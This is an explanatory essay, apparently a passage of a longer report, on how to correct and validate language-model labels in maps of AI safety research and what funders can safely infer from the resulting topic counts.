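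The model labels 8.3% of the 12,000 papers as safety research. Suppose people check 500 random papers and find 4 false positives and 6 missed safety papers. The human label minus the model's label is +1 for each missed paper, −1 for each false positive and 0 for every correct label, so the average difference is (6 − 4)/500, or 0.4%. The corrected share is 8.3% + 0.4% = 8.7%.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(v/n), where n is the number of papers checked and v is the variance of the differences. Only 10 of the 500 differences aren't zero, so v is about 0.02:

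1.96 × √(0.02/500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Now suppose the mapmaker ignores the model and uses only the human labels. If people marked 44 of the 500 papers as safety, the estimate is 8.8%. Here v is 0.088 × 0.912, or about 0.08, and the margin is 2.5 points. People would have to read about 2,000 papers to match the 1.2-point margin the mapmaker gets with the model's help.

The full formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues also includes the sampling error of the model's average. That error is zero here because the model labelled every paper in the collection.

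The corrected interval runs from about 7.5% to 9.9%. It includes the model's own figure of 8.3%, so these 500 checks don't show that the model undercounts. They do rule out a share as low as 5% or as high as 12%. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point would require checking about 2,400 papers, a fifth of the collection.

The method assumes that the sample is random, the human labels are correct, and nobody adjusted the prompt after seeing the test papers. If the error rates might have changed between years, each year also needs its own sample, so 500 papers from 2026 can't be used to correct the count for 2019.

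It also works poorly for rare topics. The correction narrows the margin only when the model's errors are rarer than the papers being counted. If a topic makes up 0.3% of a collection and the model mislabels 1% of papers on that topic label, the corrected margin is almost twice as wide as the margin from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's labels by how useful they are, and at a weight of zero only the human labels count. But 500 random papers would include only one or two on such a topic, so the result would still be too uncertain to use.

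A total can also be correct when many of the labels are wrong, as in the Dutch cybercrime example. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model got the share of hateful tweets exactly right while missing 31.6% of them and wrongly flagging 23.9% of the non-hateful ones. A map with labels like these would give the right size for the field but would be a poor guide to which papers to read.

### Reading more of the doubtful papers

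Most papers in a simple random sample are clearly off-topic. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, a method that lets people concentrate on checking papers whose labels are in doubt. Papers can have different chances of being selected, as long as every chance is known and none is zero.

Each paper then gets a pseudo-label:

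Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a statistical model's prediction of the human label, based on the language model's label and details such as the conference. The statistical model is trained on the papers that people have read. R is 1 if a person read the paper and 0 otherwise, and π is the paper's chance of being selected for reading. An unread paper keeps its prediction. For a paper that someone read, the method multiplies the prediction's error by 1/π to account for similar papers that nobody read. The statistical model never makes predictions for papers it was trained on, since that would make its errors look too small.

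Suppose several models disagree on 1,000 of the 12,000 papers and agree on the other 11,000. People read 300 papers from the first group and 200 from the second. For simplicity, g is just the language model's label.

| | Doubtful papers | Clear papers |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Read by a person | 300 | 200 |
| Papers that each error represents (1/π) | 3.3 | 55 |
| Missed safety papers found | 30 | 1 |
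| False positives found | 15 | 0 |
| Correction to the count | +50 | +55 |

The corrected count is 996 + 50 + 55 = 1,101, or 9.2% of the collection. The one error among the clear papers adds 55 papers, more than the 50 added by the 45 errors among the doubtful ones, so reading no clear papers would have missed more than half of the correction. But that 55 rests on a single abstract and is very uncertain, so this mapmaker should read more of the clear papers.

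The missed clear paper has a pseudo-label of 55, but pseudo-labels are meaningful only in averages and regressions, such as an estimate of how fast the safety share rises after adjusting for the mix of conferences.

Corrections like this can matter even when a model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression that used them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real texts, with 100 human labels per task. In a task on misinformation, the model was 78% accurate. Its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the intervals almost never contained the true share. After correction, they contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, only slightly less than the 5.0 points from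 using the 100 human labels alone.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning usually made better use of expert labels than prediction-powered inference did, but it sometimes produced odd estimates, and the researchers could not predict when. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduce false differences but cause more real ones to be missed.

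The method also requires the whole collection to be available when people draw the sample, so anyone who later adds a new year of papers has to sample from that year too. Like prediction-powered inference, it treats the human labels as correct.

### When the human labels are disputed

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested what happens when the human labels contain errors. They simulated 50,000 texts, with two fallible coders labelling a tenth of them. Methods that treated the automatic or human labels as correct underestimated the relationship between the label and another variable by 41% to 85%. Using the coders' majority label didn't help, because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Estimates of the share of texts with a given label were more accurate. With the majority label as the reference, they were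 off by less than one percentage point on average, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time.

Their solution is to add an adjudicator, an expert who makes the final decision on some of the double-coded texts. The adjudicator sees more of the texts on which the coders disagree, and a random selection of those on which they agree. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels are used to correct the model's. In the simulations, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

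Chew and Williams suggest that human coders read 10% to 20% of a collection and that an expert decide the labels for 10% to 25% of those texts. For 12,000 papers, the coders would read 1,200 to 2,400 and the expert 120 to 600. These percentages come from simulations in which over 40% of texts had the label, so a map of a rare subject may need different ones. The method also treats the expert's decisions as final, so any bias the expert has will carry over into the corrected count.

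Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label for an expert to find. They propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show how much the result could change if every ambiguous text were labelled one way or the other. For a share, the calculation is simple:

lower bound = share of papers that are unambiguous and labelled safety

upper bound = lower bound + share of papers that are ambiguous

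Suppose a map labels 60 of 1,000 papers as safety, and 50 of the 1,000 are ambiguous, including 20 of the 60. Counting none of the ambiguous papers as safety gives a lower bound of 40 papers, or 4%, and counting all of them gives an upper bound of 90, or 9%. A reasonable coder could defend many figures in this range, including the map's 6%.

The mapmaker can estimate how many of the 1,000 papers are ambiguous without reading them all. They can start with the number on which several models disagree, say 60, and correct it with a random sample. Suppose a person reads 200 random papers and decides that 5 of the disputed ones are clear and 3 of the undisputed ones are ambiguous. The net change is −2 in 200, or −1 percentage point, so the estimated ambiguous share falls from 6% to 5%. The lower bound needs a similar correction.

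This approach depends on the reader's ability to recognise ambiguity. Flagging too many papers makes the range wider than necessary, but flagging too few makes it too narrow, which is worse, so Nakamura and colleagues advise flagging a paper whenever another label is defensible. The simplest version also requires the labels of all the unambiguous papers to be correct. A fuller version uses the same random sample to correct those labels.

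Estimates can vary widely depending on how ambiguous cases are labelled. When Nakamura and colleagues reviewed 200 passages from United Nations speeches, they still found 24 ambiguous cases after refining the codebook. They then repeated a published regression on which countries present climate change as a security threat. Design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates, but labelling the ambiguous passages differently could reverse the sign of a result.

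Calculating bounds separately for each year exaggerates the uncertainty in growth factors. If the safety share was between 0.2% and 0.5% in 2019 and between 8% and 10% in 2026, the growth factor could be anything from 16 to 50. But the lowest figure counts every ambiguous paper from 2019 and none from 2026. Including ambiguous papers in both years gives a factor of 20, and excluding them from both gives 40. These two figures are more useful, provided the ambiguous papers are similar in both years.

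If the mapmaker can write a rule that decides how to label a type of paper, it makes sense to have an expert apply it and to report one corrected share. But if specialists would still defend both labels, a single figure with a narrow margin of error is misleading, and the map should give a range instead.

### Validation without human labels

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) try to avoid human labels altogether by combining labels from three or more imperfect annotators, such as different language models. If the annotators' errors are unrelated, the pattern of agreement among them is enough to estimate each one's error rates.

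Difficult texts tend to mislead several models at once, so Egami and Shin require only that the models' errors be unrelated among texts with similar features, such as length and style. They recommend using models from different families and provide a statistical check for anyone with more than three annotators. This requirement is still demanding for a safety map. If most models mistake conservative reinforcement learning for safety research, their errors are related, and the method works only if the measured features of the abstracts account for this.

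Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a different test, which checks whether a label contains enough information to recreate the text:

1. A model labels a passage, for example as "negative" in tone.
2. A model writes many new passages to fit that label, based on a general description of the original's subject, style and length.
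3. A program measures how similar the new passages are in meaning to the original. The label fails if they are less similar than chance would explain had the label been right.

The result counts only if two other conditions hold. The model must nearly always give the intended label when it labels the passages it has written, and passages written for different labels must differ clearly in meaning.

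Hansen tried this test on five financial texts with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Labels of positive, neutral or negative tone passed for all five texts, labels on a five-level scale of tone passed for three, and labels of "clear" or "vague" passed for only two. Ten labels recorded whether a text discussed a given topic. One of them was wrong, and the test rejected it along with two correct ones.

In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, 82% of the model's labels passed the test where the human annotators had all agreed, and 68% where they had agreed less. They matched the human labels 92% and 65% of the time, respectively. However, the test and the human labels often disagreed about individual sentences. About half of the sentences that the model labelled positive and people labelled neutral passed the test. Hansen suggests that the model's labels reflected information relevant to share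 prices that people had overlooked, and concludes that the test is a practical alternative to human labels.

This test is a weaker alternative for a map of research. A pass rate doesn't separate false positives from missed papers, so it can't be used to correct a count. The test also can't show that the model applies the mapmaker's definition. A model that wrongly counts conservative reinforcement learning as safety research may make the same mistake when it labels an abstract and when it writes one, so the label would pass. The test may be more useful before any human coding starts, as a quick way to find labels that are too vague. A score for relevance to existential risk would be a good one to test.

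### What a map should publish

General checklists already cover part of this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the exact model version, date and configuration, and to validate the labels against human judgement. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, has researchers fill in separate entries for models that they used for different purposes. A map of AI safety research should publish:

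- the codebook, the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the dates of the runs
- every paper in the collection with its label, including the rejected ones
- the size of the test sample, how the mapmaker drew it, and each paper's chance of selection
- the coders' original labels, their agreement with each other, and the final labels
- the number of false positives and missed papers, by year where the sample is large enough
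- the uncorrected and corrected shares with their margins of error, and the range that the ambiguous papers allow
- the shares that a second model gives under the same codebook

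## What can a funder safely infer from such a map?

A funder reading a field map usually wants to know where more money would help. The obvious argument is short: a topic has few papers, so it is neglected, so it deserves a grant. For that to hold, four things must be true:

1. The count is close to the real number of papers on the topic in the collection.
2. The collection contains most of the work on the topic.
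3. More work on the topic would do more good than more work elsewhere.
4. Someone capable would take the money and do the work.

Better labels and more human checking help only with the first.

### How few misplaced papers it takes

The AI Safety Research Tracker assigns eight of its 2,328 safety papers to strategy and forecasting. If 1% of the other 2,320 belonged there too, the topic would have about 31 papers, more than policy and governance (26) or agent foundations (27). The table repeats the calculation for other topics, changing one topic at a time.

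| Topic | Published count | If 0.1% of the other safety papers belong to it | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 659 | 674 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 36 | 57 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 29 | 50 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 28 | 49 |
| Control | 9 | 11 | 32 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 10 | 31 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 4 | 25 |

Moving 1% of the Tracker's papers, or about 23, into interpretability would enlarge that category by less than 3%. Moving them into AI welfare would make it about 12 times as large, and moving them into strategy and forecasting would nearly quadruple it. An error rate of 1% is modest compared with the result from Rao and colleagues, who had a model sort risks into seven classes and found that it disagreed with the human label 17% of the time. At that rate, a model and a human would disagree on the topic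 of about 400 of the Tracker's papers.

The Tracker's model may have wrongly excluded some papers even earlier, when it classified 53,466 papers as outside safety. A paper that forecasts AI progress could easily look like general machine learning. If one in 5,000 of those papers belonged under strategy and forecasting, the topic would gain about another 11.

Existing maps disagree about small topics. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers but 4.3% (101 papers) of the Tracker's, although both maps used DeepSeek models and cover three of the same conferences. The Tracker also includes 2026, so some of the gap may reflect real growth in these fairly new topics rather than error. But a funder who saw only one map would not know that the other's figure differs by a factor of about three.

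Broader conclusions are safer, such as that control makes up less than 5% of the Tracker's safety papers. The share would reach 5% only if the model had put 107 control papers under other topics. They would most likely be under monitoring, red-teaming and scalable oversight, because control research tests whether safeguards can stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage. Those three topics have 503 papers in total, so about a fifth would have to be misplaced. That seems unlikely, and a funder who wants to be sure can read all 503 abstracts in about a day.

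Small labeling errors can shift a lot of money when a funder divides by the counts. Suppose a donor splits $1 million among control, strategy and forecasting, and model organisms, giving more to topics with fewer papers, in inverse proportion to the counts. Model organisms, with five papers, gets about $459,000. If ten more papers on that topic, equal to 0.4% of the Tracker's other safety papers, were labeled as something else, its share should have been about $220,000.

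### Work that appears somewhere else

Even a perfect count of the Tracker's papers would miss much more of the work on some topics than on others, because the Tracker covers only conference papers. Researchers normally publish a new training method as a conference paper. A forecast of AI progress or a proposal for regulating it is more likely to come out as a report, because its intended readers are officials and funders who don't attend machine-learning conferences. The Tracker's 26 policy papers therefore count only the policy research published at three such conferences, which may be a small part of the total.

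Some safety research is never published. Delaney and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep it private because it may help competitors, because publishing it may have national-security implications, or because staff may not want to spend time writing a paper. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, since describing a defence can help attackers get round it, and that the topic may be less neglected than its paper count suggests. The same could be true of biorisk, which has three papers in the Tracker.

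A search designed for one topic can also find far more than a general map. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI agents that save memories, skills or rules from experience and reuse them later. The review searched the literature on security, machine learning, language processing and information retrieval, and collected 683 papers. That is more than the Tracker has for interpretability, its largest topic, and the Tracker has no heading for self-evolving agents. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the review includes neighbouring research and other scholarly works that it cites. But a funder who looked only at the Tracker might not realise that this literature exists.

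A quick test can show how much a map leaves out. The funder asks five people who work on a topic for their four most recent pieces of research and looks up all 20 on the map. If only two are there, a low count for the topic mostly reflects where these people publish. If 15 are there, a low count is better evidence that few people work on the topic. The five should not all come from the funder's own circle, or the test will only show how well the map covers that circle's work.

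### Is a neglected topic a good one to fund?

Funders care about neglect because of diminishing returns. The first researchers on a problem can take the most promising ideas, leaving less promising ones for later researchers. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists neglectedness as one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability (whether more money could lead to real progress). Coefficient Giving is the funder that the Tracker's safety papers credit most often.

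A common simplification is that every 1% increase in resources solves the same share of a problem. If x is the amount of work so far and k measures the importance and tractability of the problem, the total benefit is then

B = k × ln(x)

and one more unit of work adds about k / x. Counting work in papers, a topic with 8 papers offers k/8 for the next one, and a topic with 31 offers k/31. If the map says 8 and the truth is 31, the funder will overestimate the value of the next paper by a factor of almost four. And since k differs between topics, the topic with fewer papers may still be the worse choice.

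In *tlevin's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin argues that people overuse neglectedness. It is only a rough guide to tractability, because much of the existing money may be badly spent and the formula's assumption of a constant return is doubtful. It is often easier to look at the existing projects and ask whether one could improve on them. For example, tlevin notes that the world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found room to support work on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize.

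Several replies defend the idea. One commenter says that every neglected field is part of a larger field that isn't neglected, so finding good grants within a crowded field only shows that someone drew the boundary too widely. Another argues that neglect helps answer a separate question, whether somebody else will solve the problem anyway. A grant has little effect if other funders were about to pay for the same work.

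Both replies make paper counts look less useful. Whether a topic seems crowded depends on how finely the mapmaker divides the field, and a crowded topic can contain a neglected problem. The Tracker lists 657 interpretability papers, but in a 2025 call for proposals Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method for finding what a model represents internally.

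Papers also appear long after the work is funded. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on projects typically lasting six months to two years, with control evaluations among its favourite topics. Some of the resulting papers may not have reached a conference yet, so control could have a good number of funded teams but few papers. Asking other funders is a better way to find out whether they are about to act than relying on the map.

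Low funding can be a warning. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that when one of two apparently equal causes gets less money, other funders may know something about it that makes it less attractive. Researchers may likewise avoid a topic because they tried it and got nowhere, or because they found that conference reviewers don't want it. The count is the same in both cases, but the first reason calls for caution, while the second could make the topic a good choice for a funder who doesn't care where the work appears.

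A funder also needs something to compare a low count with. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, or around 12 times as much per death. Nobody has a similar measure of harm for scheming or AI welfare, so funders have to estimate how much research each deserves before they can say that it gets too little.

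### Advice that people have drawn from maps

The Tracker recommends putting more effort into improving the quality, relevance and variety of work by researchers already interested in safety than into increasing the number of papers and researchers. Its main evidence is that most growth comes from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on its list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text (16%) had one.

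Nine papers are too few to serve as a baseline, but the published totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had such a link, so the share does seem to have fallen. Correcting for the roughly 10% of affiliations that the makers think they missed raises the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Papers wrongly labelled as safety would also lower the share, because they probably come mostly from outside the listed organisations. If 222 of the 999 papers from 2026 were wrongly labelled, as in one of the growth-rate scenarios, the share would be about 20%. Papers from new organisations will also seem to come from outsiders if the list isn't kept up to date.

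The finding is probably right, but the advice doesn't follow from it. The map doesn't measure a paper's quality or its relevance to catastrophic risk, so it can't show that improving existing work is a better use of money than attracting more people. One could just as well argue that outsiders are joining readily, so funders should recruit more of them. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited researchers new to its topics to apply, on the grounds that many earlier newcomers had produced impactful work.

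The Tracker also counts how many papers acknowledge each funder. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. A 10% error in the first figure wouldn't change its rank, but a few missed acknowledgments could reverse the order of the other two. The counts don't measure how well a funder chooses what to support, which would require knowing how much each spent on research that could have led to a conference paper. They may also miss some support, since a foundation may fund a nonprofit whose staff don't acknowledge funders, and a search for "Open Philanthropy" would miss acknowledgments of Coefficient Giving.

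A funder can use the lists to find out who works on safety, but shouldn't use them to decide which group deserves more money, because the ranking of organisations depends heavily on the rules for giving credit. If only the organisation that led each paper gets credit, the top three are MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers (48 papers), the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Under this rule, a fellowship gets credit as the host even if it appears only in the acknowledgments, but a company gets credit only if its own staff led the paper. If every paper with an affiliated author counts, Google DeepMind has 107. The makers also acknowledge that their program applied the rule leniently to organisations other than companies, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. Removing five of these would put Mila behind Google DeepMind.

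### A map that also asks about incentives

Delaney and colleagues asked more narrowly which safety research AI companies are unlikely to do without outside help. Among the 80 papers in their map, they found one on model organisms, two on safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs) and none on multi-agent safety (the risks when AI systems interact). They concluded that these three approaches may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities support them.

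Besides counting papers, they considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They single out three approaches that have few or no papers and that they don't expect companies to gain much more reason to work on. They also found no papers on control, but left it off their list because of companies' incentives to work on it.

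A topic can also deserve outside funding even when companies already work on it. Delaney and colleagues found nine papers on safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous, and companies have good reasons to produce more. But a company may prefer tests that its own models will pass, so the researchers think independent funding might be valuable however much companies spend.

The case for outside help with model organisms, safety by design and multi-agent safety still rests on very few papers, found by a search that missed some relevant work and ended in July 2024. The count of zero for multi-agent safety depends on how narrowly the category is defined, since DeepMind had published research on interactions between AI systems in general. Delaney and colleagues say that their map can't identify promising grants without further work. A funder would also need to know how likely the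 research is to succeed, whether it could do harm, and which institution is well placed to do it.

### The least-covered risks in AI governance

Governance documents raise the same problem. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and similar texts about AI. The project is a collaboration between the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its pilot found that the documents gave the least coverage to AI welfare and rights, risks from interacting AI systems, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. A 2026 update, with about 1,000 documents, found the same three topics least covered.

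The published validation gives a funder little basis for treating this map as a list of gaps to fill. CSET says the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents are too few to show how well a model finds rare subjects. If one document in 20 discusses a risk, there is a 74% chance that none of six randomly chosen documents does. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview page for the project, a systematic validation study is still under way, and the team is using spot-checks in the meantime.

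One known error is that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model understood "governance failure" too poorly to support that category's place among the most-covered risks. The Initiative now lists the category near the top again, with a general warning about this bias and advice to treat the scores as broad patterns.

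The bottom of the list may be more reliable than the top. If the model tends to overstate coverage and still finds little on AI welfare, the documents probably contain little about it. But the model could miss a risk that documents describe in words it doesn't connect with the category, such as "job losses" for the devaluation of human effort.

Most of the documents behind the list come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals, so the rankings are weak evidence about regulation elsewhere. The rankings also count documents, and one strong law may do more about a risk than 50 texts that mention it. Delaney and colleagues' map covers company research rather than government texts, so although risks from interacting AI systems rank low in both maps, neither map can confirm that the other's count is right. In the Tracker, multi-agent safety has 45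 papers, more than each of eight other topics.

### How funders say they choose

Large funders describe a process based mainly on expert judgement. Coefficient Giving begins an investigation by interviewing experts and reading background material. If a cause looks promising, it does a full literature review and sometimes makes exploratory grants to learn about the area. It now gives more weight to importance than it used to and will fund a crowded cause if the problem is big enough. Its technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, works in a similar way. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises junior positions on the team that involve interviewing outside experts and writing assessments of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

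Open Philanthropy chose the 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals with the help of technical advisers. It said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant as a ranking of the most important ones. Its preferences don't follow the Tracker's counts. It favoured control evaluations, which have few papers, but set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, which also has few. It also favoured research on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, although red-teaming and adversarial robustness together have 584 papers in the Tracker. *TAIS RFP* (2025) explains that in this area Open Philanthropy was less interested in models that simply make mistakes than in models that competently pursue a goal their developers tried to forbid. A funder can't tell from topic counts whether studies of the second kind are rare.

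Two other funders give similar accounts. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund of more than £15 million, deliberately chose areas that its staff think the safety community underrates. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) drew on experts in universities, industry and nonprofits.

Some gaps exist because funders have too few people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that most desirable activities have no significant project because funders don't receive promising applications. The gaps it lists include better systems for reporting AI incidents, software to protect models from theft, and policy work in neglected countries. A map of research papers would miss most of these, because the missing output is a working organisation or software. Even an accurate map couldn't supply the founders, whom Coefficient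 Giving tries to recruit directly.

None of these statements cites a count of papers from a field map, though staff may well consult such a map during a literature review. There is no publicly documented case of a grant going to the wrong topic because a model mislabelled papers. This is only mildly reassuring, since funders rarely publish their reasons in enough detail for anyone to notice such an error. Students and small donors, who can't interview dozens of experts, may be more likely to trust a count without checking it.

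### Decisions that can tolerate the errors

A funder who ignores maps still has to judge what is neglected, usually by relying on colleagues, applicants and familiar researchers. That judgement has errors too, and nobody can look them up. Open Philanthropy's remark about its evaluators shows that even a well-staffed funder has this problem. The Tracker lists some 800 papers from 2026 with no detected link to a known safety organisation or funder, and many of their authors may be unknown to grantmakers. According to Delaney and colleagues, funders who don't know what companies are working on may also waste money duplicating that work.

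Whether a map is good enough depends on what happens if it is wrong.

| Use of the map | Effect of a labelling error | Is the map enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding researchers or reviewers for a topic | A wrong paper costs a minute, though a missed one can hide a good candidate | Yes, as a first search |
| Choosing topics to discuss with experts | One unnecessary interview, or a topic that someone else has to suggest | Yes |
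| Comparing very large topics with very small ones | Little change in the overall picture | Yes, for the conferences covered |
| Ranking topics with a few dozen papers or fewer | The order can easily reverse | No |
| Judging a funder or organisation by its credited papers | The result depends on the rules for credit | No |
| Starting or closing a grant programme | Years of money may go to the wrong place | No |

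The evidence a funder needs also depends on the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. If a count is surprisingly low, and still looks low after a day spent checking the neighbouring topics, that might be enough reason to spend $50,000 on finding out why so few people work on the problem. Before spending $5 million, a funder should know what unpublished work exists, whether other funders are already paying for more, and who would do the research.
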